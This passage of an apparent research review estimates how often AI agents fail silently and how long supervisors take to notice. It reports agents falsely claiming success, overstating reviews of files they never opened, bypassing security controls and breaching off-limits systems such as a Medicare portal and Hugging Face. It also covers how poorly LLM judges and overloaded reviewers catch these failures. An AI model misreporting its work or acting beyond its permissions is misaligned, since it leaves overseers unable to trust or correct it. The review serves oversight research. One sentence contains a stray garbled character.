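Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the number of undiscovered failures from two averages. In a steady state, the average number of items waiting equals the average rate at which they arrive times the average time each one waits. For undiscovered failures, the wait is the detection latency (L). If agents produce ten silent failures a week and people take four weeks on average to discover each one, then in the long run about 40 are undiscovered at any time. This holds whether every failure takes four weeks or some take a day and others take months, as long as the average is four weeks.

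It takes time to reach this level. The company with 80 failures in the previous section had the same two averages, and after eight weeks 35 of its failures were undiscovered. If it had relied on its list of discovered failures, it would have multiplied 5.6 failures a week by an average latency of 1.9 weeks and concluded that only 11 were undiscovered. Both figures were too low because the list left out the undiscovered failures.

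The failure rate and the detection latency should therefore come from other sources. If 5% of outputs contain a silent failure, as estimated from a random audit, and agents deliver 200 outputs a week, they produce about ten silent failures a week. Researchers can estimate the latency by planting failures and timing how long they take to be found, provided that the planted failures are as hard to find as real ones.

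A few failures that take very long to find can account for most of the undiscovered total. If people find 95% of failures after a week and the other 5% after a year, the average latency is about three and a half weeks. With ten new failures a week, about 36 are undiscovered at any time, and 26 of those are from the slow 5%. If people never find 10% of failures, the law gives no long-run figure, because the number of undiscovered failures grows by one every week while the agents run.

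### Choosing a method

A random audit is usually the best place to start when somebody can check an output against an independent record, such as a refund or booking record. It works even if nobody has noticed a failure, and its errors are easier to understand than those of the other methods. For code or long research reports, full verification may be too expensive or impossible. Several reviewers with different evidence can then establish a minimum count, and planted failures can show how much each reviewer tends to miss.

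Correcting for reporting delay suits a company with many similar agents and months of records, as long as supervision hasn't changed much. Little's law is more useful for planning. For example, a manager who expects to double the number of agents will have twice as many undiscovered failures, unless people find them sooner. If supervisors have less time for each agent and failures also take twice as long to find, the number will quadruple.

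The number of known failures is not enough to estimate how many remain unfound. A team that finds half of its ten failures and a team that finds 5% of its 100 both have five on the list. Briand and colleagues describe companies that treat an unusually low number of defects as a sign of a poor inspection. That suspicion is sensible, but a very good document also produces few defects. Setting a minimum number to find doesn't solve the problem, because inspectors may be tempted to stop once they reach it.

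The team needs to know how hard the reviewers looked and what they were able to see. In another case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, an agent reported that it had evaluated the 210 items in a software team's backlog. It had opened 24 of the 519 files and found none of the three planted defects, two of which were in files it never opened.

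## How often do software agents fail silently, and how long before anyone notices?

Researchers know much more about how often agents fail silently than about how long those failures go unnoticed. In a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, they know the correct outcome of every task, so they can count failures that nobody would have noticed in real use. But nobody relies on an agent's work in a benchmark, so researchers can't measure how long someone would take to notice a failure. They have to measure that in systems in real use, where they can time only the failures someone has found.

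### Failures that end in a claim of success

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, the benchmark compares the state of the system with the state the task required. It marked 1,730 runs as failures, and the agent claimed success in 616 of them (36%).

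| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs | False successes among all runs | False successes among runs that looked successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% | 7% |

The last two columns are calculated from Advani's counts, and the final one assumes that the agent claimed success in every run that succeeded. The final column is the most useful for a supervisor, who sees a message saying that the work is done but doesn't know which runs failed. About one in nine of these messages was false in the airline and retail tasks, compared with about one in 240 in telecom.

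How often an agent falsely claims success depends on both how often it fails and how often it admits failure. An agent that fails half as often will send about half as many false messages, even if it is no better at admitting failure. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, although it reasons at length before it answers. It tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

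In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. Agents admitted 79% of their telecom failures. Having a second party who can check may make agents more likely to admit failure, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis. The evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ from the rest in other ways.

#### How Advani identified a false success

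A program searched the agent's last message in each failed run for claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. It labelled the run a false success if it found only claims, and an honest failure if it found only admissions. The last messages in the other 361 failed runs (21%) contained both or neither, and Advani left those runs as ambiguous. If all of them had misled the customer, false successes would make up 56% of failed runs instead of 36%.

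A person then read 200 of the labelled runs and agreed with 92% of the false-success labels and 91% of the honest-failure labels. This supports the labelling, though the sample left out the ambiguous runs, which are the hardest to classify. The phrase search also can't distinguish an invented refund from a real refund that the airline's rules did not allow. Both would look like success to a supervisor who read only the message.

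#### The higher figure from AppWorld

Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music. The agent writes either "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such an entry.

This figure needs more caution than the ones from tau2-bench. It comes from much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder). Advani also excluded two of the four agent programs because they recorded success whenever they finished, and excluded runs that stopped without an entry. The two remaining programs had 1,042 such runs, and counting them as failures would lower the share of false successes to 49%. Runs that stop without an entry could still do harm, because they too could go unnoticed for a long time.

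The two AppWorld agents seldom succeeded, so 71% of their 2,014 reports of success were false. When they failed, they falsely reported success more often on easy tasks (88%) than on the hardest ones (70%). A supervisor who spot-checks only the difficult work would miss many false reports.

### Using another model to find false successes

Many companies have a second language model read an agent's work and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on about 300 tau2-bench runs, with five sets of instructions. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was not given the agent's last message. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise the best score.

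The judges appeared to take confident language as evidence that the work was done. They rated failures the agent had admitted as more likely to be failures than those it had reported as successes. In AppWorld, the agents left no closing message that could mislead a judge, but the best judge still scored only 0.54, possibly because it treated a long series of actions as a sign of progress.

Advani got better results with simple classifiers, which are small statistical programs trained on labelled runs to recognise combinations of words typical of false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were absent from the training data, and 0.95 on AppWorld, where they used the sequence of actions. A classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this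 to 0.83, but to collect them a company would first have to find some of its own false successes by other means.

Advani also reports that a classifier that flags 10% of runs for human review finds 72% of false successes, while the best judge finds 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because false successes were more common in the judge's test. The reported accuracy of the flags implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The difference in AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and it is still large. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so a person would still have to check each one.

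The judges in that test are now old, and a newer model has done better on a related task. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports and let it search the record of what each agent had done. With a one-sentence request, it found 60% of these claims, and 79% of its flags were correct. With instructions based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had already catalogued, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

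These results do not contradict Advani's directly, because checking one claim against a record is easier than deciding whether a whole task succeeded. The researchers' labels also came from the same records the model searched, so the researchers and the model would probably both have missed any agent mistake that left no trace there. Still, it would be wrong to cite the 0.65 ceiling as a limit on what language models can do today.

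### Silent failures in code

Passing tests can mislead programmers in the same way as an agent's own report, though programmers may trust the tests more. Bai and colleagues gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent programs and obtained 1,030 usable runs. Automated tools flagged 252 pieces of code that passed the available functional checks but might be insecure, and manual review confirmed that 170 were. In 82 of these the agent had left out a protection that the task required, in 52 it had introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it had added a defence that was too weak. One agent renamed some variables and added a length check, but kept the command that let an attacker run code on the machine.

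The 170 cases come to 16.5% of the runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure code, because the researchers chose their later tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is also old. The count may be too low even for these runs, since manual review covered only code that the tools had flagged.

Tests that the agent writes itself may be even weaker evidence. *FeatureArc* (2026) has coding agents extend a program in stages and checks each stage with tests that the agents cannot see. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. About 35% of all stages therefore failed the hidden tests after passing the agents' own. A supervisor relying on the agents' tests would have missed around 70% of the failed stages.

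In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents still did not notice the earlier error. When their own tests passed at the end of such a stage, the hidden tests passed only 24.5% of the time. A supervisor who expects an agent to find its own mistakes could therefore wait a long time while the agent builds more work on top of them.

### Work that newer agents only claimed to do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* has the best data on recent models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Agents had to review a collection of files and state what their review covered. The test measures only whether the agent opened the files, not the quality of the review. It is lenient, because a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened.

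In 67.9% of 1,140 review runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Its report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs. Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest version of GPT-5.6. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about the gaps. Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate parts of the review, but when they still left some unopened, 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model, did not disclose it.

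The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have read everything in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the other 25. Grok 4.6 made that false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but in another 54 it did not mention the gap. A program that compares an agent's claims with its record would therefore find nothing wrong with most of Grok's misleading reports.

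The researchers had hidden defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. Runs that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%, and runs that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%. Users in the last group, however, knew that someone still had to check the rest.

The rate in everyday use would probably be lower than 55%. The researchers built large, nested collections of files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

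#### Reports from real projects

Yang and colleagues studied agents in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

Not all of these are silent failures as defined here. One agent in the collection said that a list of pending tasks had grown to 14 when it had grown to ten, a reporting mistake that left the work intact. Others concern the work itself, as when an agent announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version, which was still running.

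The researchers examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, to see which kind was more common. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what the work achieved. The proportion could be different among wrong claims that nobody challenged. An accurate report can also describe bad work. The 37% figure is best read as a measure of how far a supervisor can rely on the report alone, not as a failure rate.

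### What users notice

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent departing from what its user expected, with 6,623 instances in total. In 679 of these instances (10.3%), the agent had reported an action it never took. One user found out later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

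The researchers say that these counts do not measure how common each failure is. People post about experiences that annoyed or surprised them, and the collection leans towards coding communities. More importantly, people cannot report failures they have not noticed, so the 10.3% is a share of noticed failures, and the true share could be much higher.

A survey in the same paper gives some idea of which failures are missing. In it, 73 experienced users read short descriptions of failures, and each judged five of the 23 types. The types they rated most severe were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). These included falsely reporting that an action was completed, bypassing a security control, and taking serious actions without asking.

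People were also more likely to have experienced the types of failure they considered easy to notice. Only five of 17 said one of their agents had bypassed a security control, while 13 of 16 had encountered excessive flattery. Security bypasses may well be rarer, but the same pattern would appear if they were common and people missed them. Only 14 to 17 people judged each type, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

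People also forget failures that they did notice. Before they saw any descriptions, participants had to recall a case in which an agent let them down. Only half described a specific failure, and none mentioned flattery. A company that asks its staff to list their agents' failures from memory will therefore get an incomplete list, because staff don't notice some failures and forget others.

### How long the failures lasted

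Yang and colleagues measured how long people and agents spent dealing with a false claim. The average was 12.7 minutes and the median 5.6, over an average of 4.3 further messages from the user. These figures include only the time the agent spent responding and running commands, not the hours or days that may have passed before the user returned to the conversation. They are therefore closer to a part of the interaction time (IT) than to detection latency (L).

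For latency itself, the most detailed evidence is Wu's study of one personal-assistant system. Four of its 22 silent failures show the range:

| What went wrong | How long it stayed silent |
|---|---|
| Every reply from the assistant reached the user as an empty message | 13 hours |
| A component could not find a file and switched to a mode without filtering | 5 days |
| A script that monitored other jobs had crashed | 7 days |
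| Backups to an external disk failed | 60 days |

Wu found that the longest-lasting failures occurred where no test ran, such as in the operating system's permissions or between a job's description and its actual schedule, rather than in complicated code. Discovery took ten to a hundred times as long as repair. If a typical repair takes half an hour, a failure would go unnoticed for 5 to 50 hours, so the repair time included in the original fan-out formula would be a small part of the total.

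#### Who noticed

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing that something seemed off. In one case the user wondered why a message had arrived in two parts, and in another why the previous day's analysis was missing. The owner eventually set aside half an hour a week to read the output without doing any programming.

The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks at the time, and most of them reported no problem during these incidents. The study did not include failures that a test caught immediately, because those never became silent. The 70% is therefore a share of only the failures that had already escaped the tests, and we can infer little from it about how many failures the tests prevented.

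Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have caught them. Those checks could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, though they could have given a partial warning in two. In 13 of the 15 cases, the checks the owner added afterwards would block at least half of the problems of the same kind. New checks therefore helped mainly against failures that someone had already discovered.

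#### How far the durations generalise

Only four of the 22 incidents involved a language model turning bad input or an internal error into a believable false account, or something very similar. In one, a daily digest announced the public release of a software version that existed only in the project's internal notes. Most of the rest were scheduling mistakes, lost error messages and similar faults that can occur in any automated system. According to Wu's summary, those four incidents went unnoticed for hours to days, but according to the description of one of them, a weekly review made up of leftover headings passed casual inspection for weeks. There is therefore less evidence about how long an agent's own false statements go unnoticed than the total of 22 incidents suggests.

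The study covers a single system, owned by the paper's author, Wu. Wu and an AI model, Claude, classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the manuscript. Wu discloses all this and has published the records, so others could check the classification. Wu also acknowledges possibly being an unusually attentive owner. With a less attentive owner, the failures would probably have lasted longer, and a smaller share would have been found through reading.

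The durations are also biased downwards, as in any list of discovered failures. The bias could be considerable here because the system had been running only since early March 2026, and the last incident in the study dates from 2 June. No failure in the study could have lasted much longer than 90 days, so the 60-day maximum reflects the length of the study more than how long such failures can last.

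The number of undiscovered failures at any time depends on how often failures occur and how long they take to discover, and the的 discovery time is also the less certain of the two. Suppose an agent handles 100 retail requests a day and produces false successes at the rate in Advani's table, about ten a day. If people discover each one after 13 hours, about six are undiscovered at any time. If discovery takes 60 days, more than 600 are. Knowing the failure rate precisely would not help much while the discovery time could be anywhere from 13 hours to 60 days.

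### Dated incidents from 2026

In 2026, several AI companies had incidents in which agents acted on systems that were off limits to them. Unlike with an unpaid refund, the affected organisation may notice the intrusion even if the agent's supervisor doesn't. These are also serious cases that companies investigated and disclosed, so they cannot show how long an ordinary failure lasts. But their dates help to separate the supervisor's discovery, which is when detection latency ends, from the notification of those affected and from public disclosure. These three events are easily confused in news reports.

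An OpenAI agent was active on Australia's Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of the activity in August, and the Australian government heard about it in September. Going by the months alone, OpenAI took between one and three months to find out, and the government had to wait between two and four. The government's delay is more important because it has to protect people's records.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, the victim and the public knew about the attack before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Measured from the first day of the attack, OpenAI's latency was nine days. Treating the date of public disclosure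 as the date of discovery would give only five.

Disclosure took much longer for breaches during safety evaluations. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. That was three to four months after the earliest breach. Google confirmed a May incident in September, three to five months after it happened. Both intervals can include weeks of investigation after someone noticed, so they are upper limits on detection latency, which may have been much shorter.

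## What makes a supervisor slow to notice a failure?

Detection latency (L) is the time until the supervisor first looks at the failed work, plus any further time until a look reveals the failure. These two parts are T/2 and T(1/q − 1) in the latency formula, and they lasted 19 and 23 hours in the online shop with the wrong prices. People look late mainly because they are attending to something else. Whether they then notice the failure depends on which evidence they examine and what they expect to see.

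### When supervisors look

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Coding agents can run for much longer, which leaves their users free to do something else.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising coding agents on tasks from the developers' own projects. Each developer worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise. From this, the researchers derived seven stages of supervision: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach (correcting the agent with another prompt), Manual Fix, and Update Assets (recording lessons in files to guide the agent later).

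The study started from Sheridan's older framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots, in which a person monitors the machine while it runs, but the developers insisted on separating Monitor from Wait. When monitoring, they read the agent's reasoning and changes as they appeared. When waiting, they might plan work for another agent or, as one said, "just watch YouTube". Many did not look closely at the work until Review, after the agent had finished.

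If an agent misreads its instructions ten minutes into an hour-long run and the developer returns half an hour after it finishes, the failure will have lasted 80 minutes before anyone could notice it, however good the review is. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, in which some developers said that a thorough plan let them leave agents running "for days without interruption". A better plan presumably prevents some failures, but any it doesn't prevent can also continue for days. The study describes these stages but doesn't measure how long people spend in each, so it doesn't show how long a typical failure lasts before someone checks the agent's work.

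#### Watching several agents at once

*ParallelPilot* interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time, and ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. The developers mostly stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took longer than expected, but they often missed these signals, especially questions and errors. One developer would return to a session and find that "it's stuck there".

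When an agent fails silently, it either sends no signal or sends the same one it would send after finishing its task. Even a supervisor who responds instantly to every signal will therefore treat the failed agent as busy or done. Supervisors can't realistically read everything the agents write, either. *ParallelPilot* cites estimates that coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. If three agents write continuously, one person can read 4% to 5% of their output.

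The researchers then built a dashboard that shows each agent's state and highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two similar projects for 20 minutes, one with the dashboard and one without. With it, the average number of agents they ran at peak rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and they completed an average of 5.69 of the six assigned tasks instead of 4.19. Their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19 out of 7.

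Participants' sense of control and their success in redirecting agents did not improve significantly with the dashboard. Asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose the dashboard and three chose working without it. One participant felt "less likely to ask follow-up questions in the terminal and deeply inspect" with the dashboard. The dashboard probably shortens the wait for an agent that asks for help, but a silent failure could go unnoticed for longer if the supervisor takes on more agents and inspects each less closely. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants did not have to review code and the researchers did not measure how accurately they verified it.

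#### When output outgrows the reviewers

Code review shows how checking can change over a longer period. Developers submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year.

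The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but they probably had less time for each change than before.

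Other data suggest that reviews can become thinner even where they remain common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people kept reviewing about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with AI, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with AI and 46% for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review.

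#### Why a steady revert rate is weak evidence

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly at the company they studied. One might expect that share to rise if less review let more bad code through, so they take the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they say they can't rule out some harm to quality.

The revert rate can stay flat while defects increase, because people revert only the defects they notice. Suppose 4% of 1,000 changes are defective and people notice and revert half of the defects. They revert 20 changes, a rate of 2%. If the defect rate then doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the defects, they still revert 20, and the number of unnoticed defects rises from 20 to 60.

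Growth in the number of changes also lowers the measured revert rate, because today's reverts undo older changes, made when there were fewer each month. If defects take two months to find and the number of changes grows by 10% a month, a true rate of 2% will appear as about 1.7%. He and colleagues mention this dilution, and also that developers may have used AI for safer changes. They found no excess of bug fixes in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, but that comparison would miss a defect that took a month to discover. To find out whether quality held, a company would learn more from thoroughly auditing randomly chosen changes from before and after the growth.

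### Whether a look reveals the failure

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested people on a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a malfunction. They detected only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. People whose only task was to monitor the gauges detected failures well in either case.

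This suggests that steady automation makes people turn their attention to other tasks, which would matter to anyone supervising several agents. It doesn't show that higher reliability alone makes detection worse, because the large difference was between constant and changing reliability. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied a situation closer to supervising an agent that almost never fails. The automation failed only once in a half-hour session, and people with several tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it happened late in the session than if it happened early.

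Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested the effect of rarity more directly in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. They had people look for tools among cluttered objects in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

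#### Tests with AI output

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two had a defect that failed the visible checks, and two had a silent defect that passed them. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

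Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they checked a specific risk in the task in only 40 and produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. In five of the 35 cases with evidence that could expose the defect, the participant did not understand what the evidence meant.

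People who fixed the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task on average, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. Part of the extra time probably went into the repair, so this doesn't prove that longer inspection finds more defects. Skill seems to matter too, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

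Participants in the same experiment may also have become complacent. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had seen one correct program in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If the result holds up, a visible failure makes supervisors more careful only briefly.

Experts in other fields also miss many errors in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people worked with an agent that operates a computer, and ten of 12 attempts at one task ended with a wrong result. Many participants reviewed only the final result, not the record of how the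 agent reached it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that when people saw no indication of uncertainty, they did not verify a language model's wrong answers significantly more than its right ones.

People supervising a reliable agent may catch a smaller share of failures than these detection rates suggest. A third of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a silent defect, and planted errors made up about a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel*. If Wolfe's result applies to supervising agents, people would miss a larger share of errors when only one output in 100 is wrong.

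#### Watching gauges and reading reports

The classic results may not carry over to supervising AI agents. Participants in a monitoring experiment know what a failure looks like, such as a needle outside its normal range. A supervisor reading an agent's report often doesn't know what kind of mistake to look for, and the report may include a misleading claim that the work is complete. Both differences make the supervisor's job harder.

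In other ways, the supervisor's task is easier than a monitoring experiment. A signal in an experiment typically lasts for seconds and can't be checked again once it is gone. A wrong report stays available, so the supervisor can reread it, compare it with the database or ask a colleague. The laboratory rates therefore correspond to check sensitivity (q) for a single look, and they don't measure how long a failure will last. Laboratory sessions also last only minutes or hours, while supervisors may work with the same agent for months and learn where it tends to fail.

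Peer review is probably a closer comparison, because reviewers also read finished work and must judge for themselves where it might be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 people reviewed a scientific manuscript with ten serious mistakes in it. They found about a third of the mistakes, and 68% of them overlooked that the manuscript's conclusions didn't follow from its results. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors. Evidently, people can miss a lot in a finished report even when no automation has made them complacent.

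No study appears to have measured how detection latency changes with the number of AI agents a person supervises. *ParallelPilot* counted agents, and He and colleagues measured the load on reviewers, but neither measured how long failures or defects went unnoticed. The closest evidence is from unmanned aircraft, where Cummings and Mitchell found more unnoticed waiting in the busier session, but everyone supervised four aircraft.

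### Can a more reliable agent leave more failures undiscovered?

A more reliable agent fails less often, but each failure may take longer to find because people check its work less often and expect it to be right. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Checking less can also be sensible. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checks short financial briefs written by another AI. It is instructed to count a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking every line is worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error. Suppose the error rate falls from 6% to 3%, checks are perfect, and the reviewer must check everything or nothing. At 6%, it should check everything, which takes 27 minutes per brief and lets no errors through. At 3%, it should check nothing. Three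 errors per 100 briefs then get through, but the average loss is 18 minutes per brief, less than the 27 minutes a check would take.

In the experiment, the AI reviewer checked more when it was told the error rate was higher, though not in the way the theory predicted. This result isn't direct evidence about people. The calculation also depends on knowing the error rate and how much harm an error would do, and a supervisor who underestimates either will stop checking too soon.

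#### When the gain in reliability is larger

The share of time an agent spends in undiscovered failure depends on the ratio of its mean time to failure (M) to the detection latency (L). If M grows tenfold, the share falls unless L also grows at least tenfold.

Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger fraction of tools when tools are rare, but this effect is much too small to cancel the gain from having fewer tools to miss. In 1,000 images, people would miss 35 of 500 tools when half of the images contain one, but three of 10 when 1% do. If rarity had the same effect on people checking agents' outputs, and they checked a more reliable agent just as often as a less reliable one, the more reliable agent would clearly be better.

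The gain can disappear if people also check less often. The next table applies the earlier formulas to invented numbers for an agent that becomes ten times as reliable.

| Situation | M | Check interval | q | L | Time in undiscovered failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20 h | 2 h | 0.8 | 1.5 h | 7.0% |
| Reliable agent, same supervision | 200 h | 2 h | 0.8 | 1.5 h | 0.7% |
| Reliable agent, less careful checks | 200 h | 2 h | 0.5 | 3 h | 1.5% |
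| Reliable agent, less frequent checks | 200 h | 20 h | 0.8 | 15 h | 7.0% |
| Reliable agent, both | 200 h | 20 h | 0.5 | 30 h | 13.0% |

If a supervisor checks a more reliable agent just as often but less carefully, only a small part of the gain in reliability is lost. A supervisor who checks a tenth as often because the agent fails a tenth as often loses all of it. If those checks are also less careful, the agent spends nearly twice as much time in undiscovered failure as the original agent did. Keeping the two-hour interval preserves most of the gain, but the supervisor then gets little of the free time expected from a reliable agent.

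If damage grows with the square of the latency, the reliable agent with less frequent checks does about ten times as much total damage as the original. Both spend 7% of their time in undiscovered failure. The reliable agent fails about a tenth as often, but each failure lasts ten times as long and does 100 times the damage.

#### When only the easy failures disappear

Suppose an agent has 100 failures a month, and people find 90 of them after an hour and the other ten after 100 hours. If a new version eliminates the 90 that were found quickly, the average latency rises from 10.9 hours to 100, only because the mix of failures has changed.

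The agent now fails 90% less often, but the total time its failures go undiscovered falls only 8%, from 1,090 hours to 1,000. This could easily happen if developers improve an agent mainly by fixing the failures they notice. A supervisor who sees 90% fewer failures may then check a tenth as often, even though failures still go undiscovered for nearly as many hours in total.

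## How far does detection delay lower the number of agents one person can supervise?

A supervisor can detect failures sooner by checking each agent more often, but every check takes time. The original fan-out formula includes only repair time. Adding checking time gives the number of agents one person can supervise within a stated limit on undiscovered failure. The calculations below use invented inputs for illustration.

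### Counting checks as well as repairs

Let c be the time one check takes. Checking an agent every T minutes takes up c/T of the supervisor's time. The agent fails once in every M + L on average, so if each repair takes R, repairs take up another R/(M + L). The number of agents is one divided by the sum:

N = 1 / (c/T + R/(M + L))

The agent in the earlier example runs correctly for M = 20 hours on average and may spend at most 5% of its time in undiscovered failure. Here we assume that a check takes five minutes and a repair takes 30. The original formula gives 1,200/30 + 1 = 41 agents. The table uses the safe check intervals worked out earlier and rounds the numbers of agents down.

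| Check sensitivity (q) | Check interval | Supervisor's time per agent: checks | Supervisor's time per agent: repairs | Agents | Agents if busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 min | 4% | 2.4% | 15 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 42 min | 12% | 2.4% | 7 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 18 min | 28% | 2.4% | 3 | 2 |

Even perfect checks cut the number of agents one person can supervise from 41 to 15. With q = 0.5, the supervisor makes about 30 checks for every failure, or 150 minutes of checking for each 30-minute repair. The delay has almost no effect on the repairs, so nearly all of the lost capacity comes from the checking needed to keep the delay short.

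The last column applies the 70% ceiling on busy time that Cummings and Mitchell cite. That ceiling does not come from people checking AI agents, so the exact figure may not carry over. But *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, gives another reason to leave some slack. It uses queueing theory to show that waits for a human rise faster and faster as the human's busy time approaches 100%. If tasks arrive at random and take ten minutes on average, its formula gives an average wait of 23 minutes when the supervisor is busy 70% of the time and 190 minutes at 95%.

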